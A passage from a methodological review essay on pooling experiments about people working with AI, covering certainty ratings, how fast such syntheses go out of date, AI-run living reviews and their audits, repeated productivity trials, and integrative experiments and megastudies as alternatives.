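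### Certainty in the pooled result

GRADE is a widely used system for rating the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and reviewers can lower it for five reasons. Vaccaro and colleagues don't report a GRADE rating, but a rough one for the 2024 synergy estimate of −0.23 might look like this:

| Reason to lower certainty | Evidence | Judgement |
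|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | No rating for each study | Unknown |
| Inconsistency | True effects vary widely, and about 42% are probably positive | Lower by one level |
| Indirectness | All results come from laboratory or online settings | Lower by one level if the question is about workplaces |
| Imprecision | The interval from −0.39 to −0.07 excludes zero | No change |
| Publication bias | It could have made the average too high or too low | Unclear |

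Certainty would be moderate at best for the claim that average synergy is negative in experiments like these. It would be low at best for the claim that synergy is negative in workplaces, because the same experiments are less direct evidence about workplaces.

Imprecision matters more for other results, such as the three results for time in Wang and colleagues' review of LLMs in clinical medicine. Indirectness is also common in medicine, because many studies test doctors on written cases instead of following patients. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) concluded that rigorous, patient-centred evidence remains scarce.

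### Making future experiments comparable

Appraisal can identify weak or incomparable experiments, but only after researchers have run them. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues proposed that the field agree on *commensurability criteria*, shared standards that would make new experiments easier to compare. The criteria cover five parts of a study:

- **Task designs:** a set of benchmark tasks for people working with AI.
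- **Quality constraints:** minimum standards that the person, the AI and the combination have to meet.
- **Incentive schemes:** how researchers pay and motivate participants.
- **Process types:** a common classification of interfaces, workflows and ways for people and AI to interact.
- **Evaluation metrics:** results for all three arms on well-defined measures.

They also proposed an open repository for raw data, code, the AI's outputs and records of each interaction. Reviewers could then calculate standard deviations themselves, check the AI's accuracy on the items that people saw, and read the prompts that produced a chatbot's answers.

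Shared standards also have drawbacks. If most researchers used the same few benchmark tasks, their results would be easier to compare but might apply to less of the work people do. A minimum standard for performance could also exclude experiments in which the AI or the human-AI combination did badly, which would bias the average upwards.

The five criteria also don't explicitly require researchers to tell participants how often each outcome occurs or how each kind of error affects their score. Those details would take only a few sentences in the instructions, and without them a later reviewer can't tell whether people used the AI badly or misunderstood the task.

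## How long a synthesis stays valid as AI systems change

Every experiment in a synthesis tested a particular AI system on people with a certain amount of practice. A pooled result can therefore go out of date in three ways:

| What changes | Effect on the pooled result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| New studies appear | It leaves out part of the evidence | Search again and add them |
| AI systems improve | It describes systems that few people still use | Repeat experiments with newer systems |
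| People learn to use AI | It describes people with less practice than today's users | Follow the same people over time |

A new search can bring in studies of newer systems and more experienced users, but it can't separate the two or remove the older results from the average. (The calculations in this part are illustrations or rough estimates, except where a source is named.)

### Sixteen months from search to publication

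The 2024 synthesis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered papers published up to 30 June 2023 and appeared 16 months later, in October 2024. Such delays are also common in medicine, where more than a year often passes between a review's first search and its publication, according to Hassan, Tariq and colleagues (2026) in *The case for transitioning to living systematic reviews*. The AI systems in the synthesis were older still, because researchers had to choose them before running and publishing each experiment.

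AI companies now release models much faster than reviewers publish. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) lists eight upgrades in just two of Anthropic's model families between February and September 2026. At that pace, about 16 upgrades would come out during a 16-month delay. In the six upgrades where both the old and new models had scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, the new model scored 5 to 18 points higher.

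The pace may also be increasing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. If so, a 16-month delay now spans as much progress as 32 months did before. METR considers the estimate very uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Its measure may also exaggerate real improvement because it relies on tasks that are easy to check.

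### Publication year in the 2024 data

Publication year was a significant moderator of synergy in the 2024 synthesis (p = 0.015). The last two columns compare the human-AI combination with each partner alone:

| Year | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | Compared with the person | Compared with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 68 | −0.56 (−0.90 to −0.21) | 0.64 | −0.21 |
| 2021 | 107 | −0.47 (−0.76 to −0.18) | 0.60 | −0.11 |
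| 2022 | 130 | 0.01 (−0.39 to 0.42) | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 2023 | 65 | 0.11 (−0.21 to 0.44) | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Recchia and colleagues point out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 show no overall effect. That doesn't mean synergy was zero in those years, since the interval for 2022 includes both the overall average of −0.23 and a gain of 0.42.

Vaccaro and colleagues saw "potential signs of progress" in these figures, perhaps because researchers were paying more attention to designs that produce synergy. They added that any progress was slow compared with the development of AI.

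The last two columns suggest a different explanation. In 2020, the combination beat people by 0.64 and fell 0.21 short of the AI, so the AI was about 0.85 better than people. The same calculation puts the AI 0.71 ahead of people in 2021, 0.24 behind in 2022 and 0.14 ahead in 2023. AI systems in general did not get worse over those years, so researchers had probably changed the tasks, participants or systems they tested. Synergy in these data is higher when people are the better partner, so this shift in relative performance alone could have produced much of the trend.

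Publication year is also a poor measure of how advanced an AI system is, because a 2023 paper may test a much older classifier. The model's release date would be better. The trend can't be extrapolated either. A straight line through the 2020 and 2023 estimates would reach about 0.8 in 2026, but AutoAnalysis found −0.35 for generative AI that year.

### Which findings should survive better AI

The next table uses the earlier switching example to show what happens as AI improves. Errors are still independent, and the switching rates are still 60% when the AI is right and 20% when it is wrong. The table sets people's own accuracy at 70% and varies only the AI's accuracy.

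| AI alone | Person with AI | Augmentation | Synergy | Cases where only the person is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81.6% | +11.6 points | +1.6 points | 14% |
| 90% | 84.8% | +14.8 points | −5.2 points | 7% |
| 99% | 87.7% | +17.7 points | −11.3 points | 0.7% |

Augmentation stays positive and grows, while synergy falls from a small gain to a large loss. ChatBench showed a similar pattern across its weaker and stronger models.

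A synergy estimate from one generation of AI shouldn't be applied to the next. Once the AI is better at nearly every task studied, people can add little, and the estimate mostly measures how often they overrule correct advice. In the 2024 data, the AI was better in 67% of comparisons. If that share rose to 90% and the average effects stayed the same both where the AI was better and where people were better, overall synergy would fall from −0.23 to about −0.44. But those averages would probably change. People might defer more to an AI that is rarely wrong, which would bring synergy closer to zero, and researchers might move on to harder tasks.

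Gains that depend on people having knowledge the AI lacks are especially likely to disappear. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked with a language model answered questions better than people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The same pattern appeared in a replication. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the gain came from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy adds less as models correctly answer more of the questions people can answer themselves.

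The conditions for synergy should last longer than any estimate of it, and testing the AI alone becomes more important as AI improves.

### Living reviews and the AutoAnalysis pipeline

Reviewers update only a minority of systematic reviews, and updates often take years, according to *Living systematic reviews in rehabilitation science can improve evidence-based healthcare*. *Living Systematic Reviews* (Elliott, Turner and colleagues, 2014) presents the living review, which its team updates as new research appears, as a way to shorten the gap between evidence and practice. *The currency, completeness and quality of systematic reviews of acute management* describes one example, a European project on brain injury whose teams repeat their searches every three months and publish the updates in the original review's supplement.

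AutoAnalysis is a living review in which AI agents do most of the work. Vaccaro and colleagues registered the protocol before running it.

| Stage | What happens | Result by 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seed search, June 2026 | The team collects papers from two databases and twelve earlier reviews | 1,759 records |
| Citation search | An agent finds every paper that cites an included paper or that an included paper cites | 15,495 records |
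| Cleaning | An agent checks bibliographic details and whether the paper is peer-reviewed | Not reported separately |
| Screening | An agent reads titles and abstracts | 2,403 papers |
| Full-text review | An agent looks for a readable copy and applies all the eligibility rules | 420 papers |
| Extraction | An agent records means, standard deviations, sample sizes and study features | 1,955 effect sizes |

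The citation search is called *snowballing* because each paper that qualifies becomes a starting point for the next cycle. It suits a living review, since a new paper on human-AI work will usually cite an older one. But however often the search is repeated, it could miss a group of studies in a separate field that neither cites the included papers nor is cited by them.

The pipeline nearly eliminates the delay between search and results, but an experiment must still pass peer review before it is eligible, and by then the AI system it used may be out of date.

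### What the checks leave untested

Vaccaro and colleagues checked a sample of 30 papers at each of three stages: screening, full-text review and extraction. They call this a sanity check because they were checking their own system. The separate audit agent ran on Claude Fable 5.1, while the pipeline used two of OpenAI's GPT models.

The audit agent agreed with the pipeline on 90% of screening decisions and 83% of inclusion decisions. Each rate comes from only 30 papers, so the true rates could be from 73% to 98% for screening and from 65% to 94% for inclusion. If the agent accepted papers at the same rate as the pipeline, Cohen's kappa would be about 0.6 for screening and 0.4 for inclusion.

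The inclusion figure may be too pessimistic, because all the disagreements were cases where the auditor couldn't get the full paper. But these cases also show that access can affect the result. The reviewing agent relies on open-access copies of papers from outside one large computing publisher, so paywalled papers may be missing, and the researchers don't say how many.

The audits provide even less evidence about eligible papers that the screening agent rejected. The agent rejected 13,092 records, and a random sample of 30 screened records would include about 25 rejections. If 2% of all the rejections were wrong, AutoAnalysis would be missing about 260 eligible papers, more than half as many as it includes, but a sample of 25 rejections would have a 60% chance of containing none of them. Independent reviewers could test this better by checking a much larger sample of rejected papers. Vaccaro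 and colleagues also call for larger independent audits that cover missed papers.

If a living review's team replaces the models behind its agents, the average could also move without any change in the evidence, because a new model might apply the eligibility rules or read a paper's tables differently. The team could detect this by running the new model on a sample of old papers before using it on new ones.

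### Why adding new studies doesn't bring the average up to date

A regularly updated average still includes all the old experiments. AutoAnalysis has 451 experiments with an average augmentation of 0.53. If the next 50 used better AI systems and averaged 0.80, the pooled estimate would rise only to about 0.56. Its confidence interval would probably shrink, but it would still be an interval for the average across old and new systems.

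Reviewers can look for change with a *cumulative meta-analysis*, which puts the studies in date order and recalculates the average after each one. This shows whether the average is drifting, but it reacts slowly because the old studies never drop out. A time-weighted analysis reduces their influence by multiplying each study's usual weight *w* by a factor that depends on its age *a*:

$$w^*=w\times 2^{-a/h}$$

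The half-life *h* is the age at which a study counts half as much as a new one. Suppose researchers publish 100 equally precise experiments a year for four years, and the average effect rises from 0.40 in the first year to 0.50, 0.60 and finally 0.70, which is the current effect.

| Method | Estimate | Width of confidence interval, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments, equal weight | 0.55 | 1.0 |
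| Half-life of one year | 0.63 | 1.2 |
| Meta-regression on date | 0.70 | 1.7 |
| Newest year only | 0.70 | 2.0 |

Estimates closer to the present are less precise because they make less use of the older data. The regression is correct only because the invented trend is a straight line. Reviewers should choose the half-life before seeing the results, so that they can't pick the one that gives the answer they want.

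None of these methods can show why the average changed. If newer experiments also use harder tasks or more experienced participants, a trend over time combines all of these changes.

### Repeating an experiment with newer AI

METR has repeated one of its own trials with newer AI. In the first trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 software developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed afterwards that it had saved them 20% of their time.

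The second trial began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

If the two trials were otherwise comparable, the ratio of task time with AI to task time without it would have fallen by about 31% between them (roughly 5% to 50%). But METR calls the new data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any improvement. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. The new trial therefore probably missed the developers and tasks that AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble recording their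 time.

Even without these problems, the trial couldn't have separated the effect of better AI from that of more skilful use, because the returning developers had gained months of experience. Field studies rarely separate the two either. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), which follows the same developers for 28 months, notes that earlier field studies observed a fixed model over a shorter period.

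A synthesis can also easily misreport new evidence, as happened with the second trial. The estimate for the original developers went from 19% slower to 18% faster, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, describes it as "essentially unchanged". METR reported the result as a "speedup of -18%", which may have misled the reviewers.

Surveys are easier to repeat, but they depend on people's own estimates. In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong the developers' estimates had been in the first trial.

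Hua compared two models over a period that left little time for people's skills to change. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua compared 297 of these developers with 8,908 who had never used Fable 5. The outcome was the share of their proposed code changes that became part of a project within a week. Access to the better model raised this share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (−1.4 to 4.3), which is not statistically significant.

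This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. The developers already got 93% of their changes accepted before Fable 5 came out, so a better model could raise that rate by at most 7 percentage points. They also approved most of the changes themselves, so the acceptance rate is a poor measure of quality. A better model might have let them attempt harder work or finish it with less effort, but neither would have shown up in the acceptance rate. Fable 5 had been available for only three days before the suspension, so they had little time to learn what it could do.

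A better design gives comparable people the same tasks with different models. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, had 300 translators complete 1,800 tasks with one of 13 LLMs or with none. Each tenfold increase in the model's training compute made them 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. The gains were four times as large for less skilled translators, so even a correct average would become outdated at different rates for different users.

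In a later experiment with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, estimated that each year of model progress cut task time by 8%. At that rate, task times would fall by about 11% during the 16-month delay of the 2024 synthesis, and by 24% between June 2023 and October 2026. These figures apply to people's speed with AI. To find out how synergy changes, researchers would also have to run each model alone on the same tasks.

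## Integrative experiments and megastudies as alternatives

A meta-analysis can only use experiments that other people chose to run. Abdullah Almaatouq, who co-wrote both of the large human-AI syntheses, has argued that such experiments often can't be combined afterwards. *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature* (Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) proposes *integrative experiments* instead. Researchers map the experiments they could run on a question, run a sample of them, and use the results to predict the outcomes of the rest.

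### The argument for mapping experiments first

The argument has six steps:

1. Social outcomes have many causes, and these causes affect one another.
2. Theories about people are rarely precise enough to show which causes a researcher can ignore.
3. Researchers therefore choose many details of an experiment, such as the pay or the time limit, more or less arbitrarily, and often don't record them systematically.
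4. When two experiments disagree, nobody can tell whether they tested different conditions, support rival theories or contain a mistake.
5. Meta-analysts inherit this problem, because they can adjust only for differences that the papers report.
6. Researchers should therefore agree on how experiments can differ before they run them.

Almaatouq and colleagues' main example is group synergy, which is similar to human-AI synergy. For a century, researchers have tested whether groups outperform the same number of people working separately, and their results still conflict. Almaatouq and colleagues estimate that describing these experiments properly could take more than 50 features of the task, the people and the way they work together.

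In the proposed integrative approach, each feature that can vary between experiments is a dimension of a *design space*, and each possible experiment is a point in it. Eight yes-or-no features give 256 possible experiments, and 30 give over a billion. Researchers therefore test a sample of points and fit a model that predicts the results at the others. They can use the model to choose the most informative experiments to run next, a method called *active learning*, and then update the model with the new results.

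In 2018, Beth Baribault and colleagues used a similar approach to test a published claim that people respond to cues they can't consciously see. They randomly varied 16 details of the original experiment, such as the colour of the cue, across nearly 5,000 small experiments. The cue affected people only in conditions where they could see it.

The argument is stronger against moderator analysis than against pooled averages. A meta-analysis can still show that published experiments found less synergy than researchers expected, and detect a large moderator such as relative accuracy. But it can't separate the effects of features that nearly always occur together, like GPT-3.5 and laypeople in the creativity studies.

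### Objections and replies

The journal published the article with commentaries from other researchers and a reply.

**Cost.** Almaatouq and colleagues assume that a typical paper costs $100,000 in labour and $1,000 in data collection, so a hundred papers would cost about $10 million. An integrative experiment that collected ten times as much data as all hundred papers combined, and took ten times the labour of one paper, would cost $2 million. This saving depends on cheap participants. METR paid software developers $150 an hour in its first trial, so $1,000 would have bought less than seven hours of their time.

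**Choice of dimensions.** Henrik Olsson and Mirta Galesic object that dimensions taken from past studies carry over the biases of those studies. The reply is that ordinary experiments have the same weakness and that researchers can revise the list. For example, if two experiments match on every listed dimension but give different results, an important feature is missing. Ordinary experiments do have this weakness, but independent teams at least differ by accident, whereas a single team that recruits everyone from the same website cannot tell whether the website affects its results.

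Marina Dubova and colleagues warn that a large experiment can commit a field to its existing methods too early. Early vision researchers used artificial images. Their small, separate experiments let them move quickly to natural images, and this move changed their theories. In human-AI research, a design space drawn up in 2021 might have covered many ways to display a prediction but left out conversation with a chatbot.

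Eugene Vaynberg and colleagues point out that two teams can use the same word for different things. This already happens in human-AI research, where some reviewers count an AI's confidence statement, such as "87% sure", as an explanation and others don't. Giving the two teams' experiments the same coordinates in the design space would hide this difference.

David Gal, Brian Sternthal and Bobby Calder argue that integrative experiments can show which variables go together without explaining why. They cite a large online experiment on moral dilemmas in which a preference for inaction was mainly Western. In a later study of a related dilemma, the preference tended to be stronger in Eastern cultures. Almaatouq and colleagues reply that a theory should be judged mainly by whether it predicts new experiments, and they accept that this puts a feeling of understanding second. Prediction may be enough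 for a hospital choosing between two tested interfaces, but for a new kind of AI, an explanation of why people reject good advice is probably a safer guide than a model fitted to older systems.

The need for large samples leads researchers to use short online tasks, and other commentators add that a sampled design may include situations that never occur in real life. Proponents reply that researchers can sample only realistic conditions if that suits their goal, and that unusual conditions may be useful for designing new technology. But recruiting thousands of radiologists would still be just as hard. The 2024 synthesis already consists entirely of laboratory and online experiments, and an integrative experiment could easily add more of them.

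### Megastudies

In a megastudy, researchers test many interventions at once, on the same outcome and in the same population. In 2021, Katherine Milkman and colleagues published a well-known megastudy that compared dozens of programmes for getting members of a gym chain to exercise more. Because the outcome and population are the same, readers can compare the programmes directly.

A human-AI megastudy might compare 20 ways of showing an AI's advice to people who all judge the same scans. It would show which worked best for those people and scans, but not whether that one would still work with a less accurate AI. Researchers also couldn't use it to predict how well a twenty-first would work, because the interventions are separate ideas that don't vary along shared dimensions. Almaatouq and colleagues regard megastudies and integrative experiments as complementary, since researchers could describe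 each intervention by its features and then look for patterns.

Megastudies also tend to exaggerate the benefit of the intervention that performs best. If all 20 interventions worked equally well and each average had a standard error of 3 percentage points, the top one would appear about 5.6 points better than it was. (This and the later calculations are illustrations, except where a source is named.) Researchers can correct for this exaggeration by testing the top intervention again on new people.

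### A completed integrative experiment

Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, applied the approach to a long-running dispute about whether groups end up better off when their members can punish each other. In a public goods game, each player chooses how many coins to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by a fixed factor and is split equally among all players. The group earns most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping their own coins. In some versions, players can pay to take coins away from others. This punishment discourages freeloading but also destroys earnings, and earlier experiments gave conflicting results on the net effect.

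The researchers varied 14 features, including group size, number of rounds and whether players could chat. They tested 360 conditions with 7,100 participants, pairing games that differed only in whether punishment was possible.

The first stage covered 320 conditions, each run once. A single group's result is very noisy, but when features interact, spreading a fixed budget across many different conditions gives more accurate estimates than repeating a few. The second stage tested the model on 20 new pairs of games, with 8 to 12 runs of each condition.

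| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of coins contributed, first stage | 73% | 80% |
| Share of coins contributed, second stage | 74% | 82% |
| Group welfare, first stage | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Group welfare, second stage | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Largest loss of welfare, second stage | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Largest gain in welfare, second stage | 0.63 | 0.81 |

Welfare is 0 if nobody contributes and 1 if everybody contributes everything. Punishment raised contributions but lowered welfare on average. In the second stage, its effect on welfare ranged from a 44% loss to a 29% gain.

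These extremes partly reflect chance. I² was 37% in the second stage, so the true effects probably vary only about 60% (the square root of 0.37) as much as the measured ones. Alsobay and colleagues argue that this I² is easier to interpret than one from a typical meta-analysis, because recruitment and procedures were the same throughout and only the games differed.

The best model predicted group earnings with punishment from the game's features and the earnings without punishment. It explained 53% of the variation in the 20 new experiments. The researchers also asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to make the same predictions. The academics' average prediction explained 2% of the variation and the laypeople's explained 5%, and none of the 553 individuals predicted more accurately than the model.

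The model's advantage over the academics is uncertain because there were only 20 test cases, and the interval for the difference in error just includes zero. The model was also the best of five on these same cases, so its score is probably a little too high. Some of its success may come from being given data on how well groups did without punishment, although the human forecasters had that information too.

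Communication mattered most to the model's predictions. When the researchers shuffled that feature's values, the model's error rose by 60%. Shuffling the next most important feature, whether coins started in the shared fund or with the players, raised the error by 18%. Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could chat. The cost and severity of punishment made almost no difference to the predictions.

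The experiment did not vary the population, and Alsobay and colleagues say their predictions would probably be less accurate across different populations. In *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), MIT Sloan's announcement of the paper's publication in Science, Almaatouq advises policymakers to run an integrative experiment in their own setting instead of applying these results directly.

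### Varying models and methods of persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) varied several features of AI persuasion within one research programme, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Their three experiments had 76,977 participants and covered 19 language models and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different prompts made them up to 27% more persuasive. The researchers concluded that training and prompting were both likely to matter more than tailoring messages to individuals or using larger models.

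The persuasion meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues had only 12 effect sizes for separating the effects of the model, the topic and the type of conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues could compare persuasion methods directly. They also checked 466,769 factual claims made by the models and found that the methods that increased persuasion also made the claims less accurate. A synthesis that pooled only persuasion scores would miss that trade-off. However, the experiments measured how well AI changes people's minds, so they don't show how well people work with it.

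### A human-AI design with four factors

There doesn't yet seem to be a comparable experiment that varies the AI's accuracy, the task and the interface together for people working with AI. In August 2026, Berger and colleagues were still calling for a systematic exploration of possible designs. A fairly simple version could have four factors:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| AI accuracy | 60%, 75% or 90% |
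| Task | Four yes-or-no tasks |
| Interface | Prediction only; prediction with explanation; person answers before seeing the prediction |
| Feedback | None; correct answer after every case |

This gives 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 72 conditions, or cells. Another eight groups of people work alone, one for each combination of task and feedback (with or without). The AI-alone scores are the accuracy levels in the table.

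With 50 people in each cell and 150 in each person-alone group, the experiment would need 4,800 participants, fewer than the public goods experiment. The person-alone groups are larger because each serves as the comparison for nine cells. If people judge 30 items each and their scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the 95% margins of error would be:

| Question | Margin of error |
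|---|---|
| Do people in one cell do better than people working alone? | ±3.2 points |
| Does feedback help people who work with the AI? | ±0.7 points |
| Do explanations help more when people get feedback? | ±1.6 points |

The 2024 data could not settle the last question because none of those experiments varied feedback. Random assignment would make the answer causal. The researchers could also report all results in percentage points, which would avoid the problems with Hedges' g.

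The main weakness of this design is that it has only four tasks. If the benefit of feedback varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 4 points, the margin of error for its average benefit across tasks in general would be at least ±4.0 points. Recruiting more people would barely reduce it.

A better plan would spread the same participants over 40 tasks. There would be 720 cells of 5 people and 80 person-alone groups of 15, again 4,800 people in total. No single cell would be informative, but the margin of error for the average benefit of feedback would fall to about ±1.4 points. The researchers could fit a model to 32 of the tasks and test its predictions on the other eight.

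The experiment and a meta-analysis would suit different questions:

| Question | Four-factor experiment | Meta-analysis of existing studies |
|---|---|---|
| Does feedback cause synergy to rise? | Yes or no, for the tasks and people tested | Only whether the two go together |
| Which features matter most? | Can rank the four it varies | Hard to separate features that occur together |
| Do unsuccessful designs go missing? | No, if the researchers report every cell | Possibly |
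| Do the results hold for other teams and populations? | Unknown if one team recruits one population | Some evidence, from many teams |
| What have published experiments found on average? | Can't answer | Can answer |

Generative AI would make the experiment harder to run. Researchers can't easily fix the accuracy of a conversation in advance, so they would have to compare stronger and weaker models, as ChatBench did. Those models may also differ in how clearly they write, which could affect how much people trust them.

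### Pooling raw data and planning studies together

Reviewers can also improve on an ordinary meta-analysis without running a huge experiment. In an *individual-participant-data meta-analysis*, they collect the raw records from finished studies instead of the published averages. They can score every experiment the same way, compare experts with novices within each study, and pool those differences. With records of each trial, they could also pool only the later trials, after people have had a chance to learn, as Berger and colleagues suggest.

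Raw data can't supply results for a condition that nobody tested. Researchers who share their data may also have found different results from those who don't. Reviewers can check for this by comparing the two groups' published averages.

In a *prospective meta-analysis*, several teams agree on the outcomes and analysis before any of them knows its results, then run separate studies and pool them. This makes it harder to leave out disappointing results. Almaatouq and colleagues describe an integrative experiment as a kind of "planned meta-analysis", and suggest that a network of laboratories could divide up the points in a design space.

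Ten laboratories could run the 40-task experiment if each took four tasks and recruited 480 people. Some could recruit doctors or students instead of crowdworkers, which would add the variety of participants that the public goods experiment lacked. At least one task should be the same in every laboratory, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a difference in results came from the tasks or the participants.
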